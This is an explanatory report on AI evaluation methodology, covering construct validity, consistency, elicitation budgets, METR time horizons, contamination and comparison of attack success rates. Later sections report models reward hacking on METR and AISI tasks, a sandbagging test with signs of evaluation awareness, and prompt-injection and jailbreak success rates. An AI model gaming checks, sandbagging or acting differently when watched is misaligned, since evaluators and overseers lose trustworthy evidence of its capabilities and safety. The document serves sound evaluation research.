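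Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the capability, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, and prepare for test questions ending up in training data. They also recommend reporting uncertainty, studying the model's errors, and arguing explicitly that the test is valid. Studying errors takes fairly little effort. If a model fails hacking tasks mostly because it can't find the flaw, the test is probably measuring something relevant, but if it fails because the practice network keeps disconnecting, the score partly measures the network's reliability.

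Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems, as their worked example. Its designers acknowledged that the problems test reading as well as reasoning, and they gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would matter less. Bean and colleagues suggest letting every model answer with a formula and having the scoring program calculate the result. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but have reservations about treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

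### Three accounts of construct validity

Following these recommendations would improve most benchmarks, but it wouldn't settle what makes a test a valid measure of a capability such as hacking. Psychologists have argued about the equivalent question for human abilities since the 1950s. Freiesleben (2026) sets out three answers in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. They can be compared using a hypothetical test of 100 practice break-ins, each of which a model passes by retrieving a secret file from a protected computer.

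On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test measures hacking skill only if that skill exists in the model and differences in it cause the differences in scores. To show this, an evaluator would need to find the parts of the model responsible for hacking, weaken them, and show that the score falls while unrelated abilities, such as translation, stay the same. This would be very strong evidence, but it is hard to get. Freiesleben points out that researchers who study the inner workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge.

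In their inferential account, Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. The evidence needed depends on how people use the score. For a release decision, the evaluator would want to know whether the practice computers resemble real ones, whether models with higher scores do better against real defences, and what would happen if the decision were wrong. The chain of reasoning from the Firefox result to a release decision is an argument of this sort. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help in working out what hacking skill is.

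He prefers the nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. It defines an ability by its place in a "nomological network", a web of expected relations with tasks and other abilities. An evaluator might say that hacking skill includes finding flaws, writing exploits and moving between computers, and that it should correlate with programming ability but very little with skill at writing poetry. Each part then needs its own test. Two independently built tests of exploit writing should rank models similarly, and the scores should predict results in a realistic exercise.

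Finally, the evaluator checks the expected relations across many models. If scores on the 100 break-ins rise with programming ability but not with skill at poetry, that supports the test. If they rise equally with both, the test may be measuring general ability. An unexpected pattern could mean that the test or the network is wrong, and there is no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because methods for designing benchmarks are still immature.

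He favors this account because it gives the word a definite meaning without requiring proof that an ability exists inside the model. It may also be more practical for AI than for people, since an evaluator can easily run another benchmark on the same model, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

The most serious objection is Borsboom's, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". The correlations come from existing models. If a developer trains its next model heavily on practice break-ins, the score could rise sharply without a similar improvement at breaking into real systems, and the old correlations would no longer be a good guide. Freiesleben replies that if hacking skill is a real cause of the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so checking for them is at least a necessary test. That seems right, but it means the method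 is better at showing that a test is bad than at showing that it is good. A company deciding whether to release an unusual model also needs evidence about that model itself.

Researchers also disagree about where the network should come from. Freiesleben suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, because people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense whatever researchers intend. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls this top-down approach misguided, since models and people are different cognitive systems. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the test results of 591 language models into abilities from that theory but couldn't get an acceptable fit. A different statistical model did fit, but it had one general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

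### Trying to measure validity

Kearns suspected that general factors of this kind mostly reflect model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so a statistical method meant to detect a shared ability may detect size instead.

Ilić and Gignac used a latent factor model, which psychologists developed for human abilities. In the model, x = Lf + e, where x is the list of a model's test scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L is how much each test depends on each ability, and e is the error particular to each test. Researchers observe only x and estimate the rest from how the scores vary together.

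The rival approach from computer science, observational scaling laws, summarises the scores as the combinations that explain the most variation, and relates those combinations to the model's scale. It does not account separately for test-specific error, so a quirk of one test's wording can affect the estimate of an ability.

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two. It keeps the error term but makes each ability depend partly on the logarithm of the model's size. It also uses S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, because scores on multiple-choice tests start near the guessing rate and can't go above 100%.

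Kearns compared the approaches on 4,395 open models, using their scores on 19 sets of puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The puzzles range from detecting sarcasm to keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets these three as abilities that emerge as models get larger, with simple counting and parsing first and keeping track of several steps last.

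The results don't clearly support Kearns's conclusion that the dominant factor was an illusion created by ignoring size. A version with the S-shaped curves and no information about size produced almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curves seem to have broken up the dominant factor. Including size did improve the measures that balance fit against complexity, but it made the fit itself slightly worse.

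The second comparison tested prediction. Kearns hid one set of puzzles at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' scores on the hidden set to predict the scores of the strongest fifth of models. The structured model had a lower average error than observational scaling laws (1.16 against 1.47) and did better on 12 of the 19 sets. This result is at most promising, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64) and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles about schedules.

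The data also limit what the comparison can show. The puzzles are artificial and multiple-choice, none of them concerns safety, and Kearns named the abilities after seeing which puzzles grouped together. Many models on the public leaderboard were probably closely related. Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, while Kearns dropped only those with missing results. Applying the method to a hacking benchmark would be harder because developers of the leading closed models rarely publish the models' sizes.

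### What a model can do and what it does every time

Even a test of the right capability leaves open whether "can" means succeeding at least once or every time. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 had five tries at each of 50 groups of crashes and failed five of the 250 tries, which gives a score of 98% however the failures were distributed. If all five failures were in one group, it solved 49 groups every time and one never. If they were in five different groups, it solved all 50 at least once but only 45 every time.

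Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft benchmark guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), explains why consistency matters for AI agents. Users can learn not to give an agent the tasks it always fails, but they can't do this if it fails different tasks on each run. An agent with a 70% chance of success on each try at a task has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent tries, but only a 24% chance of succeeding all four times.

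The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running each task five times. They recommend measuring four things besides accuracy: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with changes in wording or conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how serious its failures are. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of the first three improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks.

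Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how consistently newer models answer questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate several kinds of success. For example, if a model got five of the six right, four of its answers chosen at random would always include a correct one, but all four would be correct only a third of the time.

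| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all 16 answers in a family right. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because one mistake fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random across the questions, it would have passed only about 70% of the families. It passed 92.4% because it kept failing the same few questions, so extra tries hardly changed its score. GPT-6 Luna was much less predictable and often got the same question right on one try and wrong on another.

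Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these questions, it is rarely because they lack the capability, since nearly every model solved nearly every family at least once. That standard is generous, because a model meets it by answering one of a family's four questions correctly in one of 16 tries, even if it can never answer the other three. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. In one family, 15 of the models failed the same variant, which suggests that it required something the others didn't.

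Refusals also lower some of the consistency scores, so these scores partly measure willingness to answer. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time. Excluding its refusals would have raised its score for whole families from 63.0% to 67.4%.

These figures also aren't failure rates for everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one screening model had answered incorrectly. They don't show that people are more consistent either. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but the researchers didn't ask them the same question repeatedly or test them on the variants.

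The newest models seem to be getting more consistent on simple questions. Claude Fable 5.2 answered all 16 correctly in 73.7% of families, compared with 49.7% for Fable 5.1. This doesn't overturn the Princeton finding, which concerned agents using tools on longer tasks.

The right measure of a dangerous capability depends partly on whether the attacker can recognise a success. A program can check whether an exploit works, so an attacker can keep asking and discard the failures. A model that succeeds on 5% of tries has about a 92% chance of producing at least one working exploit in 50 independent tries. A test that gave it one try per flaw and reported 5% would greatly understate the danger. A beginner growing a virus often can't tell good advice from bad until an experiment has failed, which can take weeks, so a model that is right every time would be far more useful to them than one that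 occasionally gives excellent advice.

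## Why capability scores come out too low or too high

Extra tries, clearer prompts, more tools and a larger token budget can all raise a model's score without changing the model. An evaluator who leaves them out may conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability it actually has, a mistake known as under-elicitation. Scores can also come out too high, for instance when a model finds a hidden answer instead of solving the problem.

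### How the set-up changes a score

In an invented exercise, a model has to break into ten computers on a practice network, one after another. The evaluator first asks it to "assess the network's security", so it writes a sensible report, stops, and scores 0. The evaluator rewrites the prompt to ask for access to each computer, but the model can't run commands, so it only describes what it would do. Once it has a command line, it gets into two computers. By then the record of the run no longer fits in the model's context window, and a password from the first computer has been cut off. The evaluator sets the harness to keep a summary of earlier steps, and the model gets into five. Its next attack contains a typing error, which ends the run. If the harness lets it correct errors, it gets into seven before it runs out of tokens, and with ten times as many tokens it gets into nine. Its score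 has risen from 0 to 9 out of 10 without any change to its weights.

Elicitation can also produce large gains in practice. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more computing power in training would have.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model did clearly better when its harness used compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a shorter version that keeps what the task still needs. An evaluator using a harness without compaction would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now asks outside evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, because many users will have it.

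In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used compaction, gave the models more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

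| Benchmark | Largest usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
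| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The gains are averages across the six models, which differed a lot. The FrontierMath figures are especially rough because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so a single problem changes the score by about 8 points. Evaluators already allow millions of tokens on the two software benchmarks, so the small gains from a larger token budget there don't mean that tokens are unimportant.

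Some of the gains from resubmitting would be hard to get in ordinary use. A patient who receives five different answers from a model can't usually tell which one is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

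Feedback can also make scores unrealistically high. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model resubmit answers raised its score by 25.2 points when it was told whether it was right and by 9.3 when it wasn't. Such feedback is reasonable in a hacking test, where attackers can also tell when they have succeeded, but much less so for a question whose answer would take an expert to check.

Evaluators can also spend the same number of tokens on one long run or several short ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the budget among ten runs and counting a success in any of them raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average barely changed, and the three newest models did worse, probably because each short run ended before they could finish a difficult problem.

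### When a score is only a lower bound

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, and OpenAI notes that scores were still rising at the larger budget. The scores are therefore lower bounds, and nobody can tell from these runs how much better the models would have done with 200 million tokens.

Hard tasks can require budgets of this size. One of the ranges, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete it. In AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest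 tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for risk.

One way to check whether a score is still rising is to compare it at the full budget and at half of it. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score in percent, B is the full budget, and g is the number of points that a tenfold increase would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, g is about 3.3. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as weak growth, so this score would count as still rising even though the last 5 million tokens added only one point. By the same rule, all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

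A model whose score stops rising with more tokens has not necessarily reached the limit of its ability. On HealthBench, every model stopped gaining from extra tokens within the usual budget, but resubmitting still helped. A time limit or a poor harness can also stop a score from rising. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, but they tested only one general-purpose harness and present all their results as a conservative lower bound.

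In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described a rough pattern in which each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. An increase that size could move a model across a danger threshold. The pattern can't continue forever because success rates can't exceed 100%, and AISI is still looking for a reliable way to predict results at large token budgets from runs with small ones.

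For now, it is safest to report the whole curve of score against spending. In a note on metrics, METR (2026) suggests that a raw score is enough when spending more hardly changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to include spending. One such measure is the cost per successful attempt. Which budget matters depends on the threat model. A curve up to 100 million tokens is useful for judging a well-funded group, while the low-budget end shows what someone could do for a few dollars.

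### Tuning without fooling oneself

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a test until the score goes up can easily end up with a score that is too high. Suppose someone tries 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and every prompt gives the model a 50% chance of solving each task. The prompts are equally good, but their scores will differ by luck, and the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average. On 50 new tasks, that prompt would score about 50%. This is called overfitting, where the evaluator chooses a set-up that happens to suit one particular set of tasks.

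The remedy is to tune on some tasks and report results on others. In July 2026 a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union set out how to do this in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. The guidance is mainly for automated tests of models, but much of it also applies to agents. The evaluator divides the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

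1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts, settings and other choices.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until tuning is over and uses only for the final result.

For each change, the evaluator records what changed, why, and how it affected the score, even for settings they later dropped. Readers can then see whether the final set-up came from a few sensible fixes or from many guesses. AISI's protocol adds a small pilot study and a baseline to compare each technique against. AISI researchers also report techniques that didn't work, so colleagues don't have to try them again.

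Reading failed runs is usually more useful than trying prompts at random, because it can reveal a simple fault, such as the model repeatedly calling a tool in the wrong format. METR (2024) asked its evaluators to summarise the reason for each failure. They could count a failure against the model if, for example, it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure on the development tasks. This rule gives evaluators a reasonable place to stop, though a determined user might fix more causes.

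Holding tasks back makes the result less precise. If 25 of 100 tasks are held back for the final test, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. This is a problem for small sets of expensive agent tasks. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with few tasks may do better to tune on only a handful, or to write new ones for the final test.

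Developers differ in how much they report about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared what developers had published about it for eight leading models of late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and special harnesses. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, though the EU's code of practice asks its signatories for state-of-the-art elicitation. These five companies may have done more than they reported, but a low score is poor evidence that a model is weak when the developer hasn't described the elicitation behind it.

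### METR's time horizon

METR does less elicitation than it could when it measures a model's time horizon, to keep comparisons between models fair. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR produces the figure.

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.) For the remaining tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks. It then picks a harness for the model and fixes spurious failures on a small development set. Finally, it runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.

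Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. If b is 0.6, the 50% horizon is still two hours, but the agent reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

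The horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the agent works. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it has a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

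METR tests models in a shared set-up, so a longer time horizon is good evidence of a better model. It also checks that the model had enough tokens, but it doesn't build the best possible harness for every task, which a determined user might do.

In AISI's hacking tests, the estimated time horizon at which leading models succeed 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the token budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Testing every model with the same fixed budget can therefore understate how fast models are improving.

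### How far to trust a horizon

By mid-2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Its January update expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but METR (2026) acknowledged that only 31 took eight hours or more and that it had measured human times for just five of those. Fitting the curve requires tasks the model fails as well as tasks it can do. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the suite's hardest tasks, and METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Understanding AI). METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

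Even below that limit, the estimated horizon depends on how the analyst fits the curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. In a review of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The human times are uncertain too, and the known biases run in opposite directions. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about a task than someone who does similar work every day. But it also leaves out failed attempts, which could make the times too short, since people who gave up might have needed much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including those failures would raise models' horizons by 28–47%. The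 time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend seems more trustworthy than any single horizon. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally hard for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

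In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The longer horizon applies to work that a program can check, so a company that wants to know whether AI could run its research also needs evidence about work that a program can't check.

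### Reward hacking

A model can also fool an automatic checker by reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the evaluator didn't intend, such as finding the expected answer in a file the model shouldn't have been able to access. METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

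METR looks for such cases by using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff also search by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. The Network recommends checking any automated detector against human judgments on a sample of runs, because undetected cheating counts as success in the results. Evaluators can also prevent some cheating by isolating the test environment properly and switching off internet access when the task doesn't need it.

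Finding the cheating doesn't settle how to count it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in its standard harness. METR (2026) reported three estimates of its horizon:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
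| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting a cheating run as a failure, which is METR's standard method, can make the estimate too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the run out avoids both assumptions, but in METR's evaluation this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond others.

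Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would give a better answer. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so a clearer rule might help. Other evaluators have found cheating too, and with other models. In July 2026, AISI reported it in all of its capability evaluations for hacking.

### Refusals, leaked answers and faulty tasks

Refusals lower a capability score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 48 of the other 80. Its score is 48%, but it solved 60% of the tasks it tried. The 60% figure may also be wrong, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous-looking tasks, which may be harder or easier than the rest. The evaluator knows only that the model could have solved between 48 and 68 of the 100 tasks. OpenAI recommends reporting how many samples refusals affected. A more direct solution is to test a version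 of the model without the safeguards, as Anthropic did when it measured Mythos's hacking skill.

Contamination usually raises a score. It happens when the test questions, their answers or close variants appear in a model's training data, or when an agent can look them up during the test. If a model would normally solve half of 100 tasks but has already seen the answers to 20, it may score 60 instead of 50. McFadyen and colleagues say contamination may have affected their FrontierMath results, since newer models may have trained on the public problems.

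The best protection against contamination is to use new or private tasks. Evaluators who use public tasks can check whether a model reproduces details of a task that weren't in the prompt, which suggests it has seen the task before. METR keeps about 85% of its suite private. When it tests open-weight models, it looks for a hosting company that won't retain the data, because a private task can leak through the service that runs the model. Some public tasks are still useful for comparison. If a model does much better on them than on private tasks of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason.

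Keeping test data hidden from the evaluator as well as from the model helps prevent inflated scores. An engineer who has read the final tasks may write a prompt that suits them, even without meaning to. The score will then be too high, much as it would be if the model had been trained on the tasks.

A faulty task can push a score in either direction. A wrong answer key, a missing file or an unreliable online service makes a good solution fail. If a copy of the answer is left in the project's history, a model can pass without solving the task. If 10 of 100 tasks are impossible, a perfect model scores 90%, and a reader may mistake the missing ten points for a weakness in the model. Reading failed runs, especially on tasks that every model fails, helps evaluators find faulty tasks, and so does having a person try to solve them. Evaluators shouldn't delete every task that no model solves, though,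 because some may be hard rather than faulty.

A score can also come out too low because the tested copy of the model is faulty. A hosting company may compress the model to save money, or set it up badly, and evaluators can't tell from the average score why the model did worse. The Network recommends first trying a few exploratory tasks and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap could also arise because the developer used a better harness, but it is worth investigating before paying for the full test.

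### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. One worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested GPT-5.5 for this by suggesting to it that a high score might lead its developer to remove the capability or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a separate task.

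Apollo also read the model's reasoning, and its findings make this result less reassuring. OpenAI reports that Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of the samples, but in 0% for comparison versions of the test. This suggests that the story about consequences caused the suspicion.

There are at least two explanations for the correct answers. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have recognised a test of honesty and answered honestly only for that reason. Either would have produced nearly perfect scores. The 48% of samples without visible signs of suspicion help a little to distinguish the two, since the model answered almost all of those correctly too. But the Network warns that a model can be aware of a test without expressing it, so an evaluator can't assume that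 the model thought the consequences were real in those samples.

Evaluation awareness weakens some conclusions more than others. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, it can solve that problem, whatever it believed about the situation. Apollo's results still show that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions. A low score is less conclusive, because the model may have held back. Harmful behaviour during a test shows that the model will do such things in at least some conditions. Good behaviour is the hardest to interpret. It supports a claim about how the model acts in situations like the test, but a wider claim requires evidence that the model would act the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

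METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents inside the company, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A later model with a cleaner record might be better behaved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that evaluators can't tell which is true with a traditional pre-release test, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

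## When attack success rates can be compared

The set-up matters as much in red-teaming as in capability evaluation, though people often treat an attack success rate as a fixed property of a model. On Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons is about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. Running the same benchmark on both models helps, but concluding that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards are four times as good also requires knowing what the benchmark's attacks represent and whether the judge makes the same mistakes with both models.

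In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and their colleagues at Microsoft set out the conditions for comparing two attack success rates and argue that many published comparisons don't meet them.

### What the rate estimates

They begin with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know about future patients, so they use them to estimate survival rates in a wider population. The rates also have to be comparable. If researchers compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, the new treatment could look better even if it were no more effective, however many patients they recruited.

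An attack success rate is also an estimate of a hidden quantity, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. A threat model with three parts determines what that quantity is:

1. The success criteria define which responses count as harmful.
2. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
3. The conditions cover the attackers' access, information, resources and number of tries.

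A company might want to know how often its chatbot would help a fraudster. It could take test requests from real fraud attempts, allow ten tries at each through the public website, and count a success only if the chatbot writes a message that could deceive a customer. The hidden quantity it is estimating is then the share of these requests for which a fraudster would get a usable message within ten tries. Allowing a hundred tries, or using requests invented by the company's engineers, would change the quantity being estimated.

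The company can't observe this quantity directly, so it uses a list of test requests to represent everything fraudsters might ask and a judge to approximate a perfect application of its criteria. Two rates can therefore be compared if they meet two conditions. It must make sense to compare the underlying quantities (Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence), and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own quantity. A confidence interval doesn't establish either condition, because it accounts only for random sampling error.

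The same model can have very different attack success rates under different test conditions. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the figure reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. All these rates are for the model without extra safeguards.

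"Attack success rate" can also mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals achieved at least once. Anthropic reports both for Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. If one company published the first figure and another published the second, their models could appear to differ 58-fold even if they were equally robust.

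### Repeated attempts

If each try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Here (1 − p)ᴷ is the chance that every try fails. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of working at least once in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). In that paper, Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate against Llama 2 13B Chat for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for a rival, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But they collected 392 responses per request for their own method and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge, while they collected only one response per request for the rival. The 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at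 least one of 392 responses succeeds, and the 31% how often a single response does.

This is like comparing a two-year survival rate with a three-year one. Nobody can tell from these two numbers whether Generation Exploitation is the weaker method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival method 392 attempts as well.

They also reran part of the experiment to find out how much of the high rate came from repeated tries. Across nearly all the model settings that Huang and colleagues had used, the success rate on one try stayed at about 20%. Over 49 tries it rose much higher, and more so in some settings than in others. Changing the settings therefore did little to make a single try more effective, but it did change how the chances of success were spread across requests, which matters a great deal when an attacker can try again.

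Repetition can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attack methods on eight models, counting a success if any of about 50 tries worked. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the best method scored 88% and most scored below 60%. Their baseline, the plain harmful request sent once, succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each, with settings that varied the answers more, the rate was 83%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the result suggests that much of the attacks' apparent advantage came from the extra tries. An attack that gets 50 tries needs to be compared with a baseline that also gets 50.

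### Where the formula fails

The formula can be badly wrong when p is an average over many requests. Suppose a test uses 100 requests and finds a one-try success rate of 20%. If every request has a 20% chance of working on each try, an attacker with 49 tries per request will almost certainly succeed on all of them. But if 20 requests always work and the other 80 never do, the success rate is still 20% after 49 tries. In the second case the tries aren't independent, as the formula requires, because one failure on a request shows that every later try will fail too.

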